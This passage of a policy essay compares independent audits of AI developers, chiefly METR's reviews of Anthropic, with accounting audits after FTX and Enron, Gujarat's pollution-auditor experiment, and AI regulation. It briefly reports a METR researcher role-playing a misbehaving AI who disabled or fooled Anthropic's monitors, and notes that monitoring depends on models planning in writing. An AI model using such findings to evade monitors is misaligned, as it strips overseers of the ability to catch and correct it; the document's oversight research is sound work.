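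Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do much harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable. They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

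They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned of this opinion but can't see the examples.

METR has also tried to beat a company's monitoring system. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plot almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in writing, where a monitor can read their plans.

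### High access and heavy redactions

By then METR had already begun a far more thorough assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers who could explain them. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

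METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Most of its team judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one score, and METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An outsider with only these numbers could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up, but would have trouble concluding that it was "about twice" as fast.

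METR had more to go on, but readers can't see a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say where a redaction mattered to its findings, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

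Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the details could help every competitor do the same, which people worried about AI should not want. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

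METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

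The difference matters because Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | Verdict |
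|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The report, the survey questions and answers to METR's queries | Veto and redaction, neither used | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | Risk probably low, but misalignment not ruled out |
| 5 November 2026, speed of research | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of anything non-public, heavily used | Risk low in July, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

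Anthropic redacted nothing from the two reviews in which METR saw the least, but a great deal from the work in which METR saw the most. This isn't very surprising, because an assessor who has read only a finished report has little confidential information to reveal. Readers therefore can't take a statement such as "the company made no redactions" as a sign of openness unless they also know what the assessor saw.

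Even in November, METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. News coverage was also less cautious than METR. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's judgement was about well-specified tasks, and how far the gains carry over to open-ended work is still unknown.

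### Assessors with company laptops

On 15 October, three weeks before METR published these findings, Anthropic announced new terms, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) as "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

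Anthropic also gave up its veto, though it can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These details come from the announcement as quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

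An assessor's right to object publicly to a redaction may be more useful than it sounds. Armanino described FTX US's "Material Weaknesses" in letters to the company, and FTX US dismissed the firm. An assessor that can tell the public it was made to remove something, and that it disagrees with the removal, can embarrass the company without disclosing confidential information.

It's too early to know how much the narrower categories will change. The November assessment came out after the announcement, but Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from it. If METR's next assessment depends on similar evidence, readers can see whether less of it is redacted.

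The laptops address a different weakness, assessors' dependence on the company's candour. METR learned about the missing survey answer because Anthropic chose to disclose it. An assessor who can look through internal systems doesn't have to wait for the company to disclose such things, much as an auditor who can look up a balance in the bank's own system doesn't have to trust the client's printout. The comparison is imperfect, because the systems still belong to the company under review.

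Anthropic prefers to compare the arrangement with banking supervisors, who keep resident examiners at the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected this comparison when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first used it in September. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but in SE Gyges' view Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people to check a company like Anthropic and is too close to it socially.

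The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic made its commitment publicly and would do some damage to its reputation by removing METR, but no law would stop it. The objection about numbers is also reasonable, since six people can't follow everything that happens at a leading AI company. But two and a half people were enough to establish that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97. A small team can find a good deal if it chooses its questions well, and one bad finding may be enough to change how the public reads a company's reports.

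SE Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up the veto, which had been one of the stronger grounds for suspicion. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is particularly difficult for embedded assessors, because nobody outside the company can rerun their tests.

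Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm it pays, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In October it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI allow

Other developers have also given METR access, mostly for shorter projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission and cause harm. It considered what harm the agents were able to do, whether they had any motive to do it, and whether the companies' controls left them an opportunity.

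All four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also shared private evidence about how they controlled their agents, and METR surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI at work. Each company received a private report and could then decide which of its private evidence METR could publish, but it had no editorial control over the rest, according to METR (2026).

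These terms were better in one respect than those of Anthropic's May review, because no company had a general right to edit METR's conclusions. METR also stated that no company had withheld important information from the published version, except in cases it marked in the text. But the assessment covered only one month, from 16 February to 16 March. By the standard of Brundage and colleagues, some of its conclusions may have lapsed before anyone read them.

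OpenAI has also allowed METR to test the model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, to try to defeat the company's internal monitoring of its agents, and to carry out what METR calls a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. An investigation after an accident is valuable because the company can no longer choose a flattering example, but it comes too late to prevent the harm to the victim.

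METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, but not xAI. xAI may have private arrangements with someone else, but it had already dropped its earlier promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. The White House accord doesn't specify what a company's auditor must be allowed to see, so xAI could satisfy it with far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

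### Errors found by invitation

METR's most useful discoveries all came from documents or messages that Anthropic had given it and the public never saw: the survey form, the unanswered question, the examples of weak monitoring and the private estimate close to two. Even an expert who read only the published reports would have had to rely on the company's summary of each.

None of these discoveries overturned Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. The conclusion may have been right, or the assessors may have been able to spot weak arguments but lacked the evidence to prove a different answer. METR's own doubts about its methods make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

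In March and again in May, METR was reassured partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 without disaster. It can't count on similar evidence in future, because a model that only employees can use has no record of public use. Anthropic's August report covered some unreleased models, and for those an assessor has to rely almost entirely on the company's evidence or on tests the company permits.

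Anthropic deserves credit for inviting criticism and letting METR publish it, including the embarrassing parts. But voluntary reviews are a weak basis for comparing companies, because a company with something to hide, as FTX had, has every reason to refuse one. Readers now know more about the faults in Anthropic's risk reports than about the faults in reports from developers that have allowed no outside review, and could easily mistake the better-documented company for the worse one.

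## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

Companies usually choose, and often pay, the people who check them. FTX found Prager Metis after failing to interest other firms, and METR can read Anthropic's internal reports because Anthropic invites it to. A checker in this position may be lenient to keep the work or the access. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

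### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made many of its dirtier factories hire a private audit firm, which measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules against cheating were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

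Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a different arrangement that they tested with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants eligible for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put about half under new rules and left the rest alone. The new rules made four changes:

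1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from colleges that did not compete for these audits went back unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

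Towards the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

Under the old rules, auditors often made up their numbers. The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and that 73% of all plants were between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Reporting a figure just under the limit made a plant appear compliant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

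Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to around 5%. Some auditors still cheated under the new rules. For smoke particles, auditors reported 39% of plants just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. They reported more violations at the plants under the new rules than at the others, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

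The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts.

The regulator's enforcement practices explain why. Officials threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over. Honest audits mainly changed factories' behavior where a bad result was likely to have consequences for them.

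### Would the same rules work on accountants and AI assessors?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show whether paying auditors from a central fund would work by itself. Duflo and colleagues think each change needs the others. An auditor who gets more money but no extra scrutiny can take the money without reporting more honestly, and repeat measurements alone leave a factory free to shop for a lenient auditor. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, though something else could have changed at the same time.

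The results also cover only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had run longer. In a parallel trial, the same economists had the regulator inspect some plants more often. That did little to reduce pollution, partly because inspectors were already visiting the worst plants. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on accountants or AI assessors.

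A team of accountants may need months to learn a large company's books, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A big accounting firm also has a reputation to protect, which should make it more careful than a small pollution-auditing laboratory in Surat. But Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, reputation alone has not kept auditors reliably honest, even in markets with only a few large firms.

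They also cite a study of credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests the same conclusion as the Gujarat research.

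AI assessors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it can't do its most useful work unless Anthropic gives it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A central fund wouldn't remove that pressure. Random assignment might, if the company had to give the same access to whichever assessor it was assigned.

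The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat could reward accuracy because an engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later, but there is no comparable measurement for checking an assessor who calls a model's catastrophic risk "low".

### What changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen had a conflict of this kind as Enron's auditor before Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, the firm earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. A partner who challenged Enron's accounts could have lost the firm both sources of income.

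The following July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges now have to register with the board. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies.

The Act also stopped auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping or designing financial systems, since they would be checking their own work. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on the firm's audit of it within the past year.

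A committee of the company's independent directors now hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the chief executive is no longer supposed to make that choice. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to ten years in prison, or twenty if they do it wilfully. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must examine them too.

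Congress did not change who pays for the audit. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen had argued for requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but the Act left that out too. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so its inspectors don't depend on fees they negotiate with the firms they inspect.

Two decades of inspections have not made audits uniformly good. In 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick riskier audits on purpose, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

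### How FTX stayed outside the Act

FTX Trading was registered in Antigua, ran its business from the Bahamas and belonged to its founders and private investors. The main rules in Sarbanes-Oxley apply to companies with securities on the American public markets. FTX had no such securities, so Bankman-Fried did not have to certify its accounts, and no law required the company to have a committee of independent directors.

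Both of FTX's audit firms were registered with the PCAOB, but this gave FTX's customers little protection. The board inspects audits of listed companies and brokers, so its inspectors had no reason to review FTX's audits. A few parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply to private companies, including a ban on destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation.

A listing would have helped somewhat. Independent directors might have asked why the chief executive was signing contracts for both FTX and Alameda. Prager Metis might have taken more care if it had expected an inspector to read its unfinished file. The certification would probably have done less, because Bankman-Fried was already risking prison by lying to investors.

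Newly listed companies also get a grace period before they have to report on their internal controls. If FTX had listed in early 2022, it would probably have collapsed before any auditor had to examine its controls.

### What the White House accord copies and leaves out

The accord that six AI developers signed in September 2026 looks a lot like Sarbanes-Oxley. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's terms in enough detail to compare the two.

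| | Sarbanes-Oxley, for listed companies | The accord, for six AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Managers assess controls over financial reporting every year | The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works |
| Outside auditor | A firm registered with the PCAOB | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no stated qualifications |
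| Independence | Limits on side work, rotation of partners, a cooling-off period | Not defined |
| Board committee | Hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Oversees the auditor and receives its reports |
| Inspection of auditors | By the PCAOB | None |
| Executives' signatures | On every annual and quarterly report, with criminal penalties | On the accord itself, with no penalty |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Auditors need standards to check a company against, and under this arrangement their clients would write them. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until 2002, when Congress decided, after Enron, that even this was not independent enough.

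Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, made the most detailed complaint about these gaps. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

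Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so strict rules about qualifications would probably bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. He also has something to gain, but such undercutting did happen in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than the cost of taking the samples.

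Critics who don't sell audits have mostly objected to self-policing as a whole, as Basu did. In August, before the accord, Germer (2026) made a similar criticism of the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. He called the act a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

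The strongest support for Desai's argument comes from a study by Duflo and colleagues, who were not writing about AI and did not sell audits. They found that auditors chosen and paid by the client falsified more than a quarter of their readings, despite certification, rotation rules and the threat of losing their licence. The accord has none of these safeguards.

### Who else could choose and pay?

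Brundage and colleagues list several other parties that could pay for AI audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, and business customers in sensitive fields such as medicine. They recommend none in particular because there is so little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Stan reports that the accord's six signatories are due to hire their auditors by the same date. The accord doesn't cover how to pay them.

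Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits would want to know whether the developer's model gives dangerous medical advice, and a flattering audit would be useless to it. According to Desai, the accounting profession's American institute has joined with AIUC, a company that combines AI insurance with certification, to offer audits of AI agents with tests every three months. Two of the people who wrote the paper with Brundage work for AIUC, so they have an interest in promoting insurance.

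Insurance works less well for the largest dangers. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to find out which is more likely. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurers are better suited to everyday risks from using AI than to the deep uncertainties of developing it.

A levy avoids this problem. Each developer could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could use the money to randomly assign each developer an auditor for, say, three years and to send a second team to redo part of the audit. This would most closely follow the Gujarat rules, and it seems the most promising option on the evidence. The six companies could start it themselves without a law. They might well object to random assignment, because a developer that trusts METR with its secrets may not want a team that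 spent last year inside a competitor.

Cooling-off periods are simpler. They stop people from moving straight from an AI company to auditing it, or from auditing it to a well-paid job there. The Gujarat experiment did not test them, so the case for them depends on common sense and long use in accounting.

### Cost and scarce experts

Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they describe these figures as tentative. AI audits will cost far more, but the largest developers can probably afford them. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Desai worries more about small developers, which expensive audits could shut out of the market. Sarbanes-Oxley drew the same objection, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from having an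 auditor examine their internal controls.

Expertise may be scarcer than money. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people assessed the safety of frontier AI full time. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company can find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

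Strict independence rules would shrink this group further. Under a common rule in other fields, an audit firm should not get more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories and no one else, for equal fees, would get almost 17% from each, which exceeds both limits.

Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest some exceptions. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, but a recent employee could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction if the audit discloses the connection. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might turn out to be a front for the former employee. They also want to train academics as auditors, because academics already have many of the technical skills and may welcome the extra income.

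Most auditors have far less money than their clients, so they may also refuse the riskiest work if a developer can sue them for a critical report. Legal protection could help, but it has to be narrow, or it would raise the same problem as Prager Metis's indemnification clauses.

### Who inspects the inspectors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style body for AI, a non-profit that would set standards and redo some of the auditors' work. Since it would not be part of a government department, it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. The danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees.

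Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a body closer to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Each member developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Developers would also lend the body research and safety staff to help write the audit rules. Mark responds to the worry that the industry would capture such a body by arguing that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public.

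His point about lobbying is fair, but his design gives the companies a great deal of influence over their own audits. An engineer on loan from a developer may know exactly which test the developer's next model will fail, and will return to work there. Brundage and colleagues would instead give many of the board's seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

Governments can capture an overseer too. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Even the PCAOB is not secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

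Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the board's members, and drawing its money from several sources, to make capture by one government harder. That would take years to negotiate. They think that in the meantime customers, investors and insurers could press developers to use credible auditors, and that someone should pay for a public record of how good the audits are.

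## Would regulators with access to the records have caught FTX, and what can AI regulators see?

A company can dismiss its auditor but not its regulator, and a regulator with enough legal power can see records the company would rather hide. FTX offers a rough test of how much this matters, because it owned two small, strictly supervised businesses, and customers' assets at both survived. AI regulators mostly have less access than those supervisors did. Outside the European Union, they rely largely on what developers tell them or agree to show them.

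### The two businesses where the money was still there

Japan tightened its rules for crypto exchanges after huge thefts from Mt. Gox and Coincheck. Days after FTX failed, Japan's Financial Services Agency (2022) explained that exchanges must keep customers' assets separate from their own. They must hold customers' cash in a trust account and at least 95% of customers' crypto in "cold" wallets, whose keys are kept offline. They must also set aside enough of their own crypto to cover the rest.

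If customers have deposited 1,000 coins, the exchange can keep up to 50 of them online for daily withdrawals, but it must hold another 50 of its own in reserve. If a thief emptied the online wallet, the exchange would bear the loss instead of its customers. An outside accountant checks these arrangements every year.

FTX entered the Japanese market in April 2022 by buying a company that already followed the rules. On 10 November, regulators ordered the Japanese business to suspend trading because the parent company was in trouble. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2022) records the minister's explanation of the decision. FTX Japan told customers that their cash was in trust and their crypto in cold wallets, and the regulator told CoinDesk that it understood the assets were "preserved and segregated". Customers began withdrawing their assets in February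 2023, which is better evidence that the assets were safe than either statement.

LedgerX, an American crypto derivatives exchange, had been registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) since 2017, according to the futures industry association FIA. CFTC rules required it to keep customers' property separate and to report regularly on its finances. It usually reported monthly, but during the crisis the CFTC was in touch almost daily with LedgerX and the outside firms that held its customers' cash and crypto, according to Markets Media's *Behnam Says DCCPA Would Have Prevented FTX Collapse*.

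The CFTC called the firms that held LedgerX's customer assets, much as an auditor writes to a bank to confirm a balance. LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy filing, and a CFTC commissioner said that "not $1" of its customers' assets had been compromised as far as the agency knew, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*.

### What the Bahamian regulator knew

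FTX ran its main business from the Bahamas, but the regulator there supervised only one company in the group, FTX Digital Markets. It was incorporated in July 2021 and then registered under a 2020 law on digital assets, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Bahamas Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022). FTX Trading, the older exchange company, was Antiguan, and the commission did not supervise it or Alameda.

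On 9 November 2022 Ryan Salame, a senior executive of the Bahamian company, told the commission that customers' assets had gone to Alameda. The next day the commission froze the company's assets, suspended its registration and asked a court to appoint a liquidator. The commission said that on 12 November it moved the company's crypto to a wallet it controlled for safekeeping (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, 2022).

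The commission said at the time that sending customers' assets to Alameda without their consent would have been potentially unlawful, so the Bahamas seems to have had a rule against what FTX did. The difference from Japan was how closely anyone checked. It is unclear how much the commission had examined in the months between registering the company and hearing from Salame.

The Bahamian government defended itself by stressing how fast the commission had moved once the run began (Office of the Prime Minister of The Bahamas, *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas*, 2022). The commission did move fast, and the freeze came a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States. But that doesn't explain why the commission had not noticed anything sooner.

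The commission's head, Christina Rolle, also denied that the law had been written to suit FTX. She said her staff had "not even heard of FTX" when drafting it, according to Hartnell's *'Absolutely untrue' DARE influenced by FTX, Deltec*. This is plausible, since FTX was a year old when the law passed and moved to the Bahamas only afterwards.

The commission later claimed $221.55 million in penalties from FTX Digital Markets. A fine on a bankrupt exchange reduces the money left for its customers, and in January 2025 a court approved an agreement that put the commission's claim behind others, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Supreme Court Sanctions Agreement for FTX DM Joint Official Liquidators* (2025). The power to fine FTX was of very little use by the time the commission used it. A broader digital assets law replaced the old one in July 2024.

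| Company | Supervisor | Main protection | Customers' assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | Financial Services Agency | Cash in trust, crypto mostly offline, yearly outside check | Survived |
| LedgerX | CFTC | Separate customer property, regular reports, contact with custodians | Survived |
| FTX Digital Markets | Securities Commission of The Bahamas | Registration under the 2020 law, with little known about earlier checks | Caught up in the main exchange's shortfall |

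### Did supervision save them?

Supervision may not explain all of the difference in the table, because the two surviving businesses also differed from the rest of FTX in other ways. FTX had bought both with their staff, software and habits already in place. It had owned the Japanese one for only seven months, so the yearly check may not have happened yet. LedgerX made traders put up everything they could lose, so none could have had a credit line like Alameda's. Both businesses were also small. Someone who had to repay billions of dollars in loans would take the money from the biggest pool available, and might have left the small ones alone whatever the rules were.

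Applying the Japanese rules to the main exchange gives stronger evidence. They would have required the dollars that customers wired to Alameda's bank accounts to go into a trust account instead, so the first transfer to Alameda would have been a violation visible in bank records.

Rostin Behnam, then chairman of the CFTC, made a similar case to a Senate committee in December 2022. He said the agency's existing powers would not have prevented the collapse, even if FTX had been registered with it. He said it could have stopped what happened if it had had more authority and a "daily lens into the location of customer money and property", according to Tiber Creek Group's *Senate Ag FTX Collapse Hearing* (2022). Behnam was asking Congress for that authority, and Bankman-Fried had supported the bill that would have granted it.

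The crypto industry now makes the same argument for a newer bill, the Clarity Act. The Crypto Council for Innovation's *How Clarity Act Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026) says the bill would have required FTX to place customers' crypto with a qualified custodian and submit to continuing CFTC examination. The council lobbies for the industry and wants the bill passed, but independent custody addresses the weakness that FTX exploited.

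A daily report from FTX would have been much less useful, because the exchange was faking the daily figure for its insurance fund. A regulator would have needed the balances directly from banks and custodians, and the full amount FTX owed customers, without Alameda's debt subtracted. It would also have needed authority over Alameda, which none of the three supervisors had. With that data and authority, a competent regulator would almost certainly have found the shortfall by early 2022, when Alameda already owed the exchange more than a billion dollars.

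### What AI authorities can see today

AI laws combine four kinds of provisions that are easy to confuse. They may require a developer to publish a document or to report privately to an official. They may also let the official demand records or access to a model, or punish violations. An asterisk in the table marks a duty that the developer can meet with its own statement, without an outsider checking the evidence.

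| Regime | Duty to publish | Duty to report | Power to demand records or access | Power to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testers | None | None | None, access is by agreement | None |
| US executive order, June 2026 | None | None | None, reviews are voluntary | None |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework* and model reports* | Serious incidents* and summaries of risk from internal use* | No special power to inspect models | Up to $1 million per violation |
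| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework* and model reports* | Serious incidents* within 72 hours | No routine testing of models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training data*, and safety summaries* where needed | Detailed model reports* and serious incidents* | Documents, the model and its source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

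Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing centre in the US Commerce Department have the best technical access of any government bodies, but the companies grant it voluntarily. Their work can still be useful. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

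Government staff ran the attack themselves, so the verification was independent, but it was narrow. It did not show how well OpenAI guarded its model weights or what its unreleased models could do. A company can also decide which model to hand over and when.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted that the American centre had no basis in statute when Congress began considering this year's bills. A commerce secretary set it up in its current form, and presumably another could close it.

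President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 expanded government testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that it set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Because the reviews were voluntary, a developer that expected to do badly could decline to take part.

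### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

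The reports on internal models include information the public doesn't see, but they are the developer's summaries of its own assessments. A summary could be accurate and still be as vague as Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. The state's attorney general can bring a case and use general investigative powers to demand documents. But someone first has to suspect that a statement is false, and the law doesn't provide for routine inspections that could raise that suspicion. It does protect some employees who come forward. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

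New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble California's law, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The regulator is used to examining banks, so it may ask harder questions than an emergency agency would. But the new office won't test every model itself, so it will also rely heavily on developers' reports.

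A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to California's full duties, and a negligible share of the leading developers' revenue.

### Europe's power to look inside

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the access that would have exposed FTX. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It could fine a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover up to €900 million for violations such as refusing access.

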